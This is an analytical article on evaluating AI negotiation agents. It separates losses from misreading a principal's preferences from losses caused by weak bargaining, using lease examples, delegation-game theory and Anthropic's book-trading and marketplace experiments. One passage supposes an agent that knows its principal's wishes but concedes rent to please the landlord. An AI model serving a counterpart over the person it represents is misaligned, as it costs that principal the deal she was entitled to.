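# Understanding What a User Wants and Bargaining for It: Separating Two Sources of Error in AI Negotiation Agents

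## How an agent negotiates for someone else

An AI negotiation agent is a program that bargains on behalf of a person or organisation, called its principal. The other party, or that party's own agent, is its counterpart. Most agents in recent research run on large language models (LLMs), the technology behind chatbots, and bargain by exchanging written messages and offers. Companies already automate some of their bargaining. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) reports that in 2022 Walmart began using an automated platform from the firm Pactum for supplier contracts that human negotiators could not feasibly have handled one at a time.

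When a principal gets a poor deal, the agent may have misread what the principal wanted, or it may have understood correctly but bargained badly. The cause determines whether to improve the interview or the negotiator. This distinction matters in practice in experiments such as Project Swap (September 2026), in which the AI company Anthropic had agents trade books on people's behalf.

### From interview to signature

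Anthropic's *Project Deal*, a marketplace in which agents traded participants' belongings, followed a typical sequence. Claude, Anthropic's language model, first interviewed each participant about what to trade, what prices to ask and how to negotiate. The organisers turned the answers into instructions for a separate agent. The agents posted listings, made offers and counteroffers, and closed deals. The participants then met to hand over the goods. Once bargaining starts in an arrangement like this, an agent has little information to rely on beyond the interview.

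An agent negotiating a flat lease for a tenant has to learn what the tenant wants and then bargain for it with the landlord. They negotiate over the rent, the move-in date (1 June or 1 July) and a parking space, each of which negotiation researchers call an issue. *Learning about the opponent in automated bilateral negotiation* (Baarslag, Hendrikx and colleagues, 2015), a survey of how agents model the other side, defines an agreement as one accepted value for every issue, and a preference profile as a party's ordering of the possible outcomes.

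The agent has to reconstruct the tenant's profile from what she tells it. This step, called elicitation, produces the preference model, which is what the agent believes about how its principal values the possible deals. Suppose the tenant mentions that her present lease ends on 31 May, that she has a car, and that she can pay about €1,400 a month. These facts don't show how much the date matters to her compared with the parking space. She would pay €120 a month more to move in on 1 June, because otherwise she would spend a month between homes, but only €20 more for parking, since she seldom drives. The landlord's priorities are the opposite. He would hurry some repairs to allow the early move-in for an extra €30 a month, but he could rent the parking space to a neighbour for €90 a month.

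Each side also has a fallback. The tenant can take another flat, which would be as good for her as renting this one at €1,400 with a July move-in and no parking. The landlord has another applicant, who would pay €1,250 on the same terms. Each party's fallback sets its reservation value, which is the benefit it would get from the worst deal it should accept. Because this value is a level of benefit rather than a particular rent, the highest rent the tenant should pay depends on the other terms of the deal.

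| Package | Highest rent for the tenant | Lowest rent for the landlord | Surplus per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| July, no parking | €1,400 | €1,250 | €150 |
| July, parking | €1,420 | €1,340 | €80 |
| June, no parking | €1,520 | €1,280 | €240 |
| June, parking | €1,540 | €1,370 | €170 |

The surplus is the difference between the two rents, which is the value a deal creates beyond what both parties would have without it. The move-in date and the parking space determine the size of the surplus, and the agreed rent determines how it is divided. An agent that treated "about €1,400" as a fixed ceiling would wrongly reject a June move-in without parking at €1,450, which would leave the tenant €70 a month better off than her fallback, yet accept a July move-in without parking at €1,390, which would leave her only €10 a month better off.

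Once the agent has a preference model, it can start exchanging offers. In the alternating offers protocol, a common set of rules, the two sides take turns proposing deals until one accepts or time runs out. The tenant's agent might open with June, parking and €1,300. The landlord answers with July, no parking and €1,450, which is worse for the tenant than the other flat, so the agent should walk away if he won't improve his offer. The agent then offers to drop the parking space if the landlord brings the date forward, and they settle on June, no parking and €1,400. The tenant has given up parking, worth €20 to her, for the earlier date, worth €120. The landlord has kept the parking space, worth €90 to him, and the earlier date costs him €30. Negotiators call trading one issue for another log-rolling, and it works because the parties attach different weights to the same issues.

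Each party is now €120 a month better off than with their fallback. The deal is also Pareto-efficient, meaning that no other lease would make one party better off without making the other worse off. July with parking at the same €1,400 is not efficient, because it leaves the tenant only €20 better off and the landlord €60, so both would gain by switching to the current deal. Efficient deals can still divide the gains differently. June without parking at €1,510 is also efficient, but the tenant gains only €10.

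Meeting in the middle on every issue tends to miss such trades. In *From Overload to Convergence*, Parmar and Silpasuwanchai (2026) had people negotiate a rental with an AI landlord. One possible issue was which utilities the rent would include. The middle option of seven gave the tenant 55 points and the landlord 65, for a total of 120. Including all utilities and cleaning gave them 100 and 35, for a total of 135, but neither side could discover this from its own payoffs alone. The landlord would also lose 30 points by moving from the middle option to this one, and so has no reason to agree unless the tenant makes up the loss on another issue. Only negotiators who bargain over packages of issues can therefore gain the extra 15 points.

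### Three abilities that come apart

The agent needed three abilities to get the June lease. It had to know that its principal cared more about the date than about parking, find out or guess that the landlord's priorities were the reverse, and use both pieces of knowledge to make an offer the landlord would accept. People who can explain what the other side wants can usually make use of it, so it is often reasonable to infer one of these abilities from another in people, but the same inference is much less reliable for LLM agents.

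Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, tested whether agents that can identify a counterpart's priorities also benefit from doing so. Their agents negotiated a car purchase covering ten issues, and each side had private weights for how much each issue mattered. In some runs, an agent's instructions included a ranked summary of the other side's priorities. Halfway through the talks, these informed agents identified the other side's main priorities in their written reasoning with an accuracy of roughly 0.7, well above that of uninformed agents.

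Informing only the seller did not help sellers much. On a scale from 0 (the walk-away point) to 1 (the ideal deal), it raised the buyer's average result by 0.069 and lowered the seller's by 0.044. With 100 negotiations per condition, the seller's loss is less than twice its standard error and may be noise, but there is no sign of the expected gain. The turn-by-turn record suggests why. Sellers moved their offers towards what they thought the buyer wanted, and got little or nothing on their own priorities in exchange. In the lease example, the agent would learn how much the landlord values the parking space, then let him have it for little or nothing in return.

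Predicting a counterpart's next action may also be more useful than knowing their preferences. An agent can know that the landlord values the parking space without knowing that he will agree to June once the agent gives it up. In *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators*, Hua, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to negotiate and measured how well it inferred the counterpart's preferences and predicted their next action. Trained versions that predicted the next action better tended to get better deals, while skill at inferring preferences showed little relation to the deals. This correlation comes from versions of a single small model, so it is limited evidence, but it is consistent with the car sales.

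Both experiments supplied each agent with its own side's preferences. Neither of them could therefore show whether an agent knows its principal.

### What "preference modelling" usually means

That omission is normal in the field, and it is easy to miss because "preference modelling" usually means modelling the counterpart's preferences, not the user's. *ChargingBoul* (2025), which describes an automated bargaining agent, uses the phrase for approximating the issues and values that the opponent prefers, so that the agent can estimate what any bid is worth to the other side. *Preference Estimation via Opponent Modeling in Multi-Agent Negotiation* (2026) describes an agent that keeps a list of hypotheses about the opponent, each combining a set of weights on the issues with a pattern of preferences over the options. The agent in *ASTRA* (2025) has a component named "Preference Asker", which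 questions the negotiating partner rather than the user. If the reply is unclear, the agent assumes that the partner's preferences are opposite to its own.

An agent can model more than its counterpart's preferences. *The current state of automated negotiation theory* (2020), a literature review, also lists the opponent's deadline, rule for accepting offers and bidding strategy as worth learning. By contrast, this research mostly assumes that the agent already knows what its principal wants. Baarslag and colleagues start from agents that already have a preference profile, and their survey excludes methods that ask the user direct questions.

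Modelling the user and modelling the counterpart share some techniques, as Baarslag and colleagues point out, but the agent has different evidence for each. A user is willing to share her preferences with her own software, or at least does not try to misrepresent them. A counterpart withholds information for fear of exploitation, even when openness would benefit both sides, so the agent has to infer the counterpart's preferences from the offers it receives.

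In one respect, the principal is harder for an agent to understand than the other party is, because she is not in the conversation. When a landlord dislikes an offer, he refuses it, and the agent learns something about what he wants. But if the agent wrongly concludes that the tenant it represents needs parking, the landlord has no reason to correct it, and the negotiation can go smoothly and still end in a lease she does not want.

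### One poor lease, two causes

Suppose two agents, A and B, each bring the tenant the inefficient lease from above: July, parking, €1,400. It leaves her €20 a month better off than the other flat would, but another lease at the same rent could have left her €120 a month better off.

Agent A misread the interview. It gave great weight to the car, valuing parking at €120 a month and the June date at €20. It bargained well given those values. They made July with parking the package with the largest surplus, €180 a month, and the agent secured €120 of that for its principal by its own estimate.

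Agent B correctly estimated, to the euro, how much the tenant valued each term. It asked for a June date and parking. When the other side refused the date, Agent B gave it up without asking for anything in return and signed, even though it had valued the date above parking.

A's failure is an understanding gap, the part of a shortfall caused by errors in the preference model. B's is a bargaining gap, the part caused by how the agent negotiated, given what it believed its principal wanted. The bargaining gap includes mistakes about the counterpart. For example, an agent that knew exactly what the tenant wanted could still steer towards July with parking if it thought the landlord cared about the date and had no use for the parking space.

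The signed lease is the same in both cases. The rent gives no clue, since it is also €1,400 in the good lease. Prices can be a poor guide even to what the parties cared about. In the car negotiations of Cosentino and colleagues, the final price was much more closely related to the first price anyone named than to the weight either side put on price.

Agreement rates are no better as a measure of how well an agent serves its principal. Hua and colleagues included a scheduling task in which an agent negotiated a meeting time for its principal. Before any training on this task, the agent secured a meeting in 92% of its games, but the principal got zero value in 63% of them, which means either no meeting or the worst of the slots open to both sides. Training lowered the share of games with a meeting to 74% and the share with zero value to 35%. The agent had received its principal's valuation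 of every slot, so the early failures cannot come from faulty elicitation. Without that knowledge of the experiment's setup, a user who saw only badly timed meetings on her calendar could not tell whether the assistant had never learned her preferences or had given in to everyone who asked.

Averages over many negotiations can also mislead because they combine how often an agent reaches a deal with how good its deals are. Vaccaro and colleagues ran about 120,000 negotiations between agents whose instructions came from 253 competition entrants. In the cases with several issues, agents with warmer instructions earned more points overall than colder agents because they reached a deal more often, but they earned fewer points when there was a deal. A ranking by average points would place the warmer agents higher and hide their worse terms.

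Sourbut, Hammond and Wood (2024) make a similar distinction for delegation in general. In *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*, they model principals who each delegate decisions to a machine, and one of their examples is a self-driving car that takes the wrong road. The car may have an alignment problem, meaning that its objective differs from its passenger's, as when it takes the motorway although the passenger prefers the beach route. Or it may have a capability problem, meaning that it has the right objective but cannot work out the best route. They require their measures to treat the two as independent, so that any degree of alignment can occur with any degree of capability.

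An observer could tell A from B only by knowing what each agent believed about the tenant, or by running the negotiation again with those beliefs corrected. With the true figures, agent A would have reason to pursue the June date. Agent B already had them and could easily sign the same lease again.

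## How to divide the shortfall into two parts

To measure the two gaps, an evaluator has to compare the deal an agent reached with deals it did not reach, such as the one it would have reached with a correct preference model. Let U be the principal's true utility, which measures how much each possible deal is worth to her, and let V be the agent's model of U. Let A be the agent, so that A(V) is the deal it reaches when it bargains for V. Let R be a reference bargainer, which the evaluator chooses as a standard of good negotiation. The benchmark outcome is R(U), the deal R reaches when given U.

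The actual deal is worth U(A(V)) to the principal, and the benchmark outcome is worth U(R(U)). To split the difference, the evaluator adds another deal, R(V), which the reference bargainer would reach if it had the agent's beliefs about the principal:

U(R(U)) − U(A(V)) = [U(R(U)) − U(R(V))] + [U(R(V)) − U(A(V))]

The first bracket, the understanding gap, compares two deals made by the same skilled bargainer, one using the true preferences and one using the agent's version of them. The second bracket, the bargaining gap, compares two negotiators working from the same beliefs, right or wrong. U(R(V)) cancels out, so the two gaps add up to the shortfall. The formula uses the true utility U for every deal because the tenant is bound by the lease she gets, whatever her agent thought of it. If an agent bargains differently between runs, each term is an average over many runs, and a run without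 a deal counts at the reservation value.

Suppose the four possible combinations of negotiator and preferences give the principal these values:

| | With the true preferences (U) | With the agent's model (V) |
|---|---|---|
| Reference bargainer | 10 | 7 |
| Agent | 8 | 4 |

The agent's actual deal is worth 4 and the benchmark outcome is worth 10, so the shortfall is 6. The understanding gap is 10 − 7 = 3 and the bargaining gap is 7 − 4 = 3.

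### Why the order of correction matters

The formula replaces the negotiator first, which raises the result from 4 to 7, and then corrects the preferences, which raises it to 10. An evaluator could instead correct the preferences first, by giving the agent the true values and letting it negotiate again. This is an oracle intervention, a test in which the agent receives the correct value of something it normally has to infer. It raises the result from 4 to 8, so the understanding gap becomes 4 instead of 3. Replacing the negotiator afterwards adds the remaining 2. Both orders account for the full shortfall of 6, and there is no arithmetic reason to prefer one.

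They differ because the value of a correct preference model depends on who uses it. Here it gains the agent 4 and the reference bargainer 3. The difference, 3 − 4 = −1, is the interaction between the two causes. Correcting the preferences alone gains 4 and replacing the negotiator alone gains 3, but doing both gains 6 instead of 7 because the two corrections partly fix the same problem. This could happen if the reference bargainer gets good terms even on issues it thinks are minor, so that wrong priorities do less harm.

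The interaction can also be positive. Suppose an agent gives up whatever the other side refuses, and ends with a deal worth 4 whether or not its preference model is correct. If the reference bargainer still gets 10 with correct preferences and 7 with incorrect ones, correcting the preferences first gives an understanding gap of 0 and a bargaining gap of 6, while replacing the negotiator first makes both gaps 3. Cosentino and colleagues found that car sellers showed no gain from learning the buyer's priorities, which suggests that agents can fail to use good information, although that information was about the counterpart.

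One compromise is to average the splits from the two orders, which gives an understanding gap of 3.5 and a bargaining gap of 2.5 in the original example. With two causes, this average equals the Shapley value, a game theory rule that credits each contributor with what it adds, averaged over every order in which the contributors could join. The average is a fair way to report one pair of numbers, but it doesn't predict the effect of any actual change. A company would gain 4 by perfecting the interview and keeping its negotiating agent, or 3 by switching to the reference bargainer and keeping the interview. Publishing all four values is therefore more useful than publishing either split.

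Some of the four values are easier to obtain than others. An evaluator who knows the principal's true preferences can find U(A(U)) by running the same agent again with those preferences. The gain from this test, U(A(U)) − U(A(V)), is the only comparison that does not depend on the reference bargainer R, so it stays the same whichever benchmark the evaluator prefers.

V can also be hard to establish. An LLM agent's preference model may consist only of interview notes and whatever the agent infers from them, with no table of values to inspect. An evaluator can ask the agent to rank possible deals or can infer its priorities from the offers it makes, but the two methods may disagree. If the agent ranks the deals correctly but negotiates as though it had other priorities, the loss counts toward the bargaining gap under the first method and toward the understanding gap under the second.

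### When a misunderstanding pays

Either gap can be negative. In the lease example, suppose the reference bargainer picks the package with the largest surplus and sets a rent that splits it evenly. With the tenant's true preferences, it agrees on June without parking at €1,400, which leaves her €120 a month better off than the other flat would.

Now suppose the agent overstates the tenant's wish for a low rent and sets her ceiling for each package €60 too low. June without parking is still the best package, but the agent's ceiling for it is €1,460 instead of €1,520. Evenly splitting the surplus the agent believes exists gives a rent of €1,370, which leaves the tenant €150 a month better off. The understanding gap is €120 − €150 = −€30. It is negative because the error made the bargainer hold out for a lower rent than it would have with accurate information.

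The same error can lose her the flat. If the landlord's lowest acceptable rents were all €200 higher, a June lease without parking at €1,500 would still leave each side €20 a month better off, but the agent would believe that no lease was worth signing. A negative understanding gap therefore shows that an error helped in a particular negotiation, not that the agent understood its principal. To assess understanding, evaluators should measure the preference model's accuracy separately.

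Economists have long studied a deliberate version of this effect, called strategic delegation, in which a principal gains by choosing an agent whose aims differ from her own. An overstated wish for a low rent works similarly, but by accident.

### Choosing the benchmark

The reference bargainer affects both the size of the shortfall and how it divides. The simplest one to use is the best reply to a fixed counterpart. The evaluator holds the landlord's behaviour constant and works out the best lease anyone could have got from him. If the landlord follows a known rule, such as accepting any lease that leaves him at least €60 a month better off than his fallback, the evaluator can calculate that lease exactly.

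This standard is demanding because the reference bargainer knows the landlord's rule, while the agent has to guess it. The bargaining gap therefore includes whatever the agent loses through reasonable uncertainty about the landlord. The result also applies only to that landlord. A person or another LLM might respond to firmer bargaining by becoming firmer too, in which case the best reply to this landlord would no longer work.

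Game theory offers benchmarks in which both sides respond to each other. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) takes its standard from two classic results. John Nash showed in 1950 that only one deal meets a few conditions for a reasonable bargain, and that this deal maximises the product of the two sides' gains over their fallbacks. In the lease example, where the parties can adjust the rent freely, this means choosing the package with the largest surplus and splitting that surplus evenly. Ariel Rubinstein reached essentially the same answer in 1982 by modelling the bargaining process itself. In his model, the two sides take turns making offers and both lose from delay, and only one pair of strategies has each side always giving its best reply to the other.

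Agent A from the lease example shows how much the choice matters. It confused the tenant's priorities and signed for July with parking at €1,400, a lease worth €20 a month to her. The table gives her monthly gain from the reference bargainer's lease when it uses her true preferences and when it uses agent A's beliefs, along with the resulting gaps.

| Benchmark | With true preferences | With agent A's beliefs | Understanding gap | Bargaining gap |
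|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best reply to a landlord who insists on gaining €60 | €180 | €20 | €160 | €0 |
| Best reply to a landlord who accepts his lowest rent | €240 | €80 | €160 | €60 |
| Even split of the surplus | €120 | −€10 | €130 | −€30 |

Against the landlord who insists on €60, agent A got the best lease available for what it believed, so the whole shortfall is an understanding gap. Against the more yielding landlord, it also paid €60 more than it needed to, which is its bargaining gap. Under the even split, the reference bargainer with agent A's beliefs would have paid €1,430 for July with parking, €10 more than the lease is worth to the tenant. Agent A paid €1,400, which is €30 less than the reference bargainer, so its bargaining gap is −€30. Agent B knew the tenant's preferences and signed the same lease, so it has no understanding gap in any row, and its bargaining gap is the entire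 shortfall of €160, €220 or €100.

Both game-theoretic results assume that each side knows what the other wants. Real negotiators usually don't, and *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) builds on a theorem by Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite that covers this case. When the parties' values are private, in general no set of bargaining rules can both guarantee efficient deals and give everyone a reason to be truthful. A landlord who would accept €1,280 gains by claiming that he needs more, and such claims sometimes prevent a deal that would have suited both sides. A benchmark that assumes full information therefore includes some value that no bargainer could reliably collect, and the formula counts that value as part of the bargaining gap.

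A more modest benchmark compares an agent with the other agents its principal could have sent. In *Measuring Competition and Cooperation in LLM Bargaining*, Smithline, Mascioli and colleagues treated the choice of LLM agent as a move in a larger game and estimated that game's equilibria from the agents' results in dividing a set of items. In equilibrium, no principal could do better by switching to another candidate agent. But if every candidate shares a weakness, the benchmark has it too, and the bargaining gap will look smaller than it is.

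### The best outcome for a whole market

When many agents trade with each other, an evaluator may prefer to compare the result with the allocation that gives all participants together the most value. This is a natural standard for the organiser, but it can be a poor one for an individual, because that allocation may give her less than she could have got for herself.

Suppose the tenant and another flat-hunter, Tom, want the same two flats at fixed rents. The first flat would leave the tenant €120 a month better off, and the second €90. Tom would gain €110 from the first and €20 from the second. The best allocation gives Tom the first flat and the tenant the second, for a total of €200. The other way round, the total is €140. If the tenant's agent gets her the first flat anyway, the market falls €60 short of its benchmark, but she is €30 better off than in the best allocation. Tom could pay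 her between €30 and €90 a month to swap, and both would gain, but if side payments are impossible, she has no reason to give up the flat.

The causes of the shortfall change as well. If the tenant got the first flat only because Tom's agent wrongly thought he liked the two flats equally, the market's loss of €60 is an understanding gap, but the tenant lost nothing and her agent made no error. Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) attributes most of its market's shortfall to information that the agents lacked about participants. This finding describes the market as a whole and doesn't show what a given participant lost.

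Joint value can rise even when one side does worse. *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions* reports on more than 5,000 negotiation games with over 30 models. As the agents became more capable, they produced more joint value, and the stronger agents also took more from the weaker ones. An evaluator who measured only joint value would record an improvement in games where the weaker agent's principal may have lost out.

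### Control and cooperation in delegation games

The formula treats one principal at a time, while the theory of delegation games by Sourbut and colleagues covers all the principals together. Each combination of the agents' choices gives every agent a payoff based on its own objective and every principal a separate payoff based on what he or she wants. A control problem arises when an agent fails to act in line with its principal's preferences. A cooperation problem arises when the agents do badly together, even if each serves its principal faithfully. Either problem can come from alignment or from capability, so the theory has four measures, each with a perfect score of 1.

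The full version of the self-driving car example has two cars, each choosing between the autobahn and a beachfront road. By its own objective, a car scores 6 for the autobahn and 2 for the beachfront. Congestion costs each car 3 points if both take the autobahn and 2 if both take the beachfront. The passengers' payoffs are different:

| First car, second car | Cars' payoffs | Cars' total | Passengers' payoffs | Passengers' total |
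|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autobahn, autobahn | 3 and 3 | 6 | 2 and 3 | 5 |
| Autobahn, beachfront | 6 and 2 | 8 | 3 and 3 | 6 |
| Beachfront, autobahn | 2 and 6 | 8 | 4 and 6 | 10 |
| Beachfront, beachfront | 0 and 0 | 0 | 3 and 0 | 3 |

*Individual alignment* is the similarity between an agent's preferences and its principal's. Payoffs have no natural unit, so Sourbut and colleagues put them on a common scale by subtracting a constant from each player's payoffs and dividing by a measure of their size. Alignment is then 1 minus half the distance between the two sets of payoffs, so identical preferences score 1 and exactly opposite preferences score 0. The first car scores 1/3, since its payoff is highest when it is alone on the autobahn, while its passenger would rather be alone on the beachfront. The second car scores 5/6, since its preferences are nearly the same as its passenger's.

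*Individual capability* measures how well an agent pursues its own objective, given what the others do. It is 1 for the best possible response and 0 for the worst. If the second car is on the autobahn, the first car gets 3 points for joining it and 2 for taking the beachfront. Joining it therefore earns a score of 1, even though the passenger's payoff falls from 4 to 2.

The other two measures apply to the agents as a group. *Collective alignment* compares each agent's preferences with the group's total payoff, and gives more weight to agents with stronger preferences. It is 1/3 here, because the cars cannot both have the autobahn to themselves. *Collective capability* measures how far the agents improve on purely selfish play, starting from the worst Nash equilibrium. In a Nash equilibrium, no agent can gain by changing only its own choice. This game's only Nash equilibrium has both cars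 on the autobahn, for a total payoff of 6. The best total is 8, so individually capable cars that reach a total of 7 have a collective capability of 0.5.

How well the cars do is a poor guide to how well their passengers do. Suppose the cars choose their roads at random, with probabilities that give them an average total of exactly 7. The passengers' average total, out of a possible 10, can still be as high as 9.125 if the first car usually takes the beachfront, or as low as 5.5 if it usually takes the autobahn.

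### What the theory proves about principals' welfare

The main theorem sets an upper limit on the principals' shortfall, which is the difference between the best average payoff they could have had and the one they get. In words:

principals' shortfall ≤ misalignment + r × (individual errors + missed cooperation) + remainder

The misalignment term adds up each agent's lack of individual alignment, weighted by the strength of its principal's preferences. The individual-error term is how far imperfect choices could lower the agents' average payoff below that of their worst equilibrium. The missed-cooperation term is the gap between the average payoff at that equilibrium and the agents' best average payoff, multiplied by 1 minus their collective capability. The factor r converts the agents' units into the principals'. The remainder accounts for differences between the agents' conversion rates,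 and is zero if the rates are equal or if all the agents have the same preferences.

Unlike the formula for the two gaps, the theorem is an inequality. Its terms limit how much misalignment and poor play could each add to the shortfall, and therefore show which problems an engineer has to fix before good results are guaranteed. The actual shortfall may be far below the limit, so the terms don't show how much of a particular loss came from each problem.

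Solving only some of them may achieve very little. Sourbut and colleagues illustrate this with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by acting selfishly whatever the other does. They show that two perfectly aligned and individually capable agents can still leave their principals with almost none of the possible gains. They also construct a game whose only equilibrium gives everyone the ideal outcome, but in which slightly imperfect choices can lead to nearly the worst one.

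Agents that are perfectly aligned with their principals, perfectly capable and perfectly cooperative reach an outcome that is Pareto-efficient for the principals, but it may favour the wrong principal and so fall short of the largest total. In the road example, the first passenger's payoffs vary by only 2 points and the second's by 6, while both cars' payoffs vary by 6. If each car adopted its passenger's preferences but kept its own scale, the cars' total would give the first passenger's preferences three times their real weight. Agents that maximised this total would favour the first passenger even in some cases where the second lost more than the first gained.

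The experiments tested the theory on randomly generated games. In the main one, Sourbut and colleagues raised one measure at a time and kept the others at 0.9. At each step they generated 25 games with about ten possible outcomes each, and calculated the principals' average payoff over the outcomes that agents with those scores could reach. The principals did better as each of the four measures rose. Alignment mattered more than capability, which Sourbut and colleagues attribute to how easy it is to coordinate in such small games. The pattern held in games with up to about 1,000 outcomes, though the theorem's limit became looser as the games grew. The experiments involved no language models or bargaining, so they support the mathematics but don't show which problem is larger in practice.

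Another experiment tested how well the four measures could be estimated from samples of play in 100 random games. Alignment was far easier to estimate than capability, because judging capability requires comparing an agent's results with better ones it could have had, and an agent of fixed ability may never produce those. But the observer could see the payoffs of both the agents and the principals. An LLM negotiator's objective is hidden, so its alignment would be much harder to estimate.

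### Where the categories match the two gaps

Individual alignment is the closest measure to the understanding gap, but it also counts disagreements that never affect a deal. Sourbut and colleagues include every possible outcome, even those that sensible players would never reach, because they hold that how a game turns out does not change how far two preferences agree. If the tenant's agent underestimates how much she would hate a flat without heating, it is less aligned with her, but the understanding gap is still zero if every flat on offer has heating.

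Alignment also concerns what an agent pursues, whereas V is what it believes its principal wants, and the two can differ. For example, an agent might know the tenant's preferences perfectly but concede rent because it also tries to please the landlord. In a delegation game this is an alignment problem. In the two-gap formula the entire loss is a bargaining gap, because the preference model is correct. The remedy is to change the agent's instructions or the model it runs on, since a longer interview would not help.

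Individual capability corresponds to part of the bargaining gap, particularly when the benchmark is the best reply to a fixed counterpart. However, capability measures success by the agent's own objective, while the bargaining gap measures loss by the principal's true utility. An agent with a mistaken preference model could therefore have low capability and a negative bargaining gap, if it bargained badly for the wrong thing and left its principal better off by accident.

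Collective capability is a property of all the agents together. If the tenant's and the landlord's agents never discover that they could trade the parking space for the earlier date, they have failed jointly. The two-gap formula would attribute the tenant's entire loss to her own agent, because the reference bargainer replaces only that agent. Collective alignment reflects a conflict of interest that would limit even the reference bargainer, so its effect is already included in the benchmark outcome and is not part of either gap.

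The largest mismatch concerns how the parties divide the surplus. The theory uses the principals' average payoff, which stays the same when a euro moves from one to the other. A June lease without parking creates a surplus of €240 whether the rent is €1,400 or €1,510, so neither lease falls short by the theory's standard. But the second lease is €110 a month worse for the tenant, and the two-gap formula includes that loss.

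## Trading books through agents: what the shortfall consisted of

Project Swap used participants' own answers to check what their agents had inferred about them. Anthropic published the results on 24 September 2026. Employees at six of its offices (201 people, according to the French technology news site Clubic) each brought in a book they wanted to give away and chatted with Claude for about five minutes about what they liked to read. An agent running on Claude then pitched each person's book on an open trading floor, where it haggled and struck deals with other people's agents. The aim was for everyone to go home with a summer read they would enjoy.

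The participants also ranked ten books by interest, and Anthropic used these rankings to score how well each agent represented its person. In the two-gap formula, the chat produces the agent's preference model, V, and the ranking stands in for the person's true preferences, U.

Project Deal, the earlier market for employees' belongings, had no such check. Its 69 participants had $100 each to spend, and in the version that counted, their agents closed 186 deals worth just over $4,000. The interviews lasted less than ten minutes and often produced little detail. One agent judged its principal's taste well but didn't know what he owned, and bought him exactly the snowboard he already had. Anthropic surveyed the participants afterwards, but their opinions of finished deals were a poor measure of how well their agents had done. Participants with a weaker model got worse prices, yet the average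 fairness rating was 4.06 for the weaker model's deals and 4.05 for the stronger model's, on a scale where 4 means fair to both sides. A separate ranking of books doesn't depend on anyone noticing a bad deal.

Swapping books is also simpler than selling belongings. Each person starts with one book and trades it for another, so an evaluator can describe the result by listing who ended up with which book.

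### What 61% agreement means

Ten books make 45 pairs, and for each pair an evaluator can check whether the agent and its person ranked the same book higher. The agents matched their people on 61% of pairs, or about 27 of the 45, while guessing would match on 22 or 23.

Statisticians often express such agreement as a rank correlation called Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs that match minus the share that don't. If there are no ties, tau here is 0.61 − 0.39 = 0.22. Identical rankings score 1, unrelated rankings score 0 on average, and reversed rankings score −1.

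Anthropic calls the result "surprisingly good for such a short conversation", and it is certainly more than luck. A single agent ranking ten books at random could easily score 38% or 62%, but the average of 201 such agents would almost always fall within two percentage points of 50%.

For a trade, what matters most is whether the agent recognises the books its person would like best. The 61% figure doesn't show this directly, but a standard model of imperfect rankings, the Mallows model, gives an idea. It assumes that each additional pair in the wrong order makes a ranking less likely by a constant factor. With a factor of 0.85, the average agreement is 61%, and the book that the agent ranks first would have these chances of pleasing its person:

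| Where the person ranks the agent's first choice | Agent with 61% agreement | Random choice |
|---|---|---|
| First | 19% | 10% |
| In the top three | 48% | 30% |
| In the bottom five | 31% | 50% |
| Average position | 4.2 | 5.5 |

An agent like this avoids many bad books but usually misses the best one. Given a free choice of the ten books, it would pick one from the half its principal likes least almost a third of the time.

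Even if all the agents were equally skilled, about one in six would get fewer than half of the pairs right by bad luck. Their skill may also have varied. The average would be 61% if half the agents matched their people on 72% of pairs and the other half did no better than guessing. In that case, the most useful improvement would be to identify the people Claude had failed to understand and ask them more questions.

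It is also unclear how much of the 11-point improvement over guessing came from the chat. Some books are more popular than others, so if 61% of people prefer a certain thriller to a certain field guide, an agent that always puts the thriller first will be right about that pair 61% of the time without any chat. A fairer baseline would be the ranking Claude produces before it learns anything about the person, or the average ranking of the other participants.

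Knowing which books are popular is little help in deciding who should get which. If everyone prefers the thriller to the field guide by the same amount, the total value is the same whoever gets the thriller. Trading raises total value only when tastes differ, so an agent that scored 61% mainly by knowing which books are popular would contribute less to a good allocation than one would expect from its score.

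### The best possible allocation

To say that a market fell short, an evaluator needs to know how well it could have done. If the evaluator knows how much each person values each book, finding the allocation with the highest total value is a routine calculation called the assignment problem. But a ranking gives only the order of someone's preferences, not their strength. The evaluator could award ten points for a first choice, nine for a second and so on, though this assumes that the step from first to second matters as much as the step from ninth to tenth. Someone who badly wants one book and doesn't care about the other nine would get the same scores as someone with mild preferences among all ten.

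Top trading cycles, a well-known method for exchanges without money, avoids this problem by using only the order of each person's preferences. Everyone points to the owner of the book they like best among those still available. There is always at least one closed loop, which may be one person pointing to herself. The people in the loop take the books they chose and leave, and the rest start again. Nobody ends up with a book they like less than their own, and no group could have done better by trading only among themselves. The result may still have a lower total value than the assignment that maximises points, because that assignment can require some people to accept a worse book for the benefit of others. For this reason alone, a market of voluntary trades could fall short of the points benchmark even with perfect information and perfect trading.

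Both methods also require each person's opinion of every book on offer. Aldridge (2026), in *Multi-Dimensional Matching*, illustrates how demanding this is with a family that has to rank 50 schools differing in test scores, arts, class size, safety and distance. With 201 participants in six offices, an average office would have about 33 books. If each office traded separately, a ranking of ten would cover less than a third of them, and an evaluator would have to estimate the rest.

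Aldridge studies markets in which people say how much they care about each feature of an object instead of ranking whole objects. To calculate an object's value to a person, multiply its rating on each feature by the weight the person gives that feature, then add the results. If a reader weights suspense at 3 and history at 1, a book rated 2 for suspense and 4 for history is worth 3 × 2 + 1 × 4 = 10 to that reader. An agent that learns from a short chat that someone likes long historical novels has to infer in a similar way how much that person would value books the chat didn't mention.

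Estimates of this kind can fill in a benchmark's missing values, but if they came from Claude, the agent under test, the benchmark would include Claude's misunderstandings and the understanding gap would look too small. Clubic reports that a score used to compare models and instructions in Project Swap came from Claude's ranking of the books. Such a score can reveal differences in bargaining, but an agent that misread its principal and won her the wrong book would score as highly as one that won her the right one.

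### Whether missing information was the larger cause

Anthropic concludes that the agents traded well, and that the market fell short mostly because the agents lacked information about the participants. Its summary doesn't give a percentage for this split. The wording would fit either order of correction, replacing the negotiator first or correcting the agents' beliefs first.

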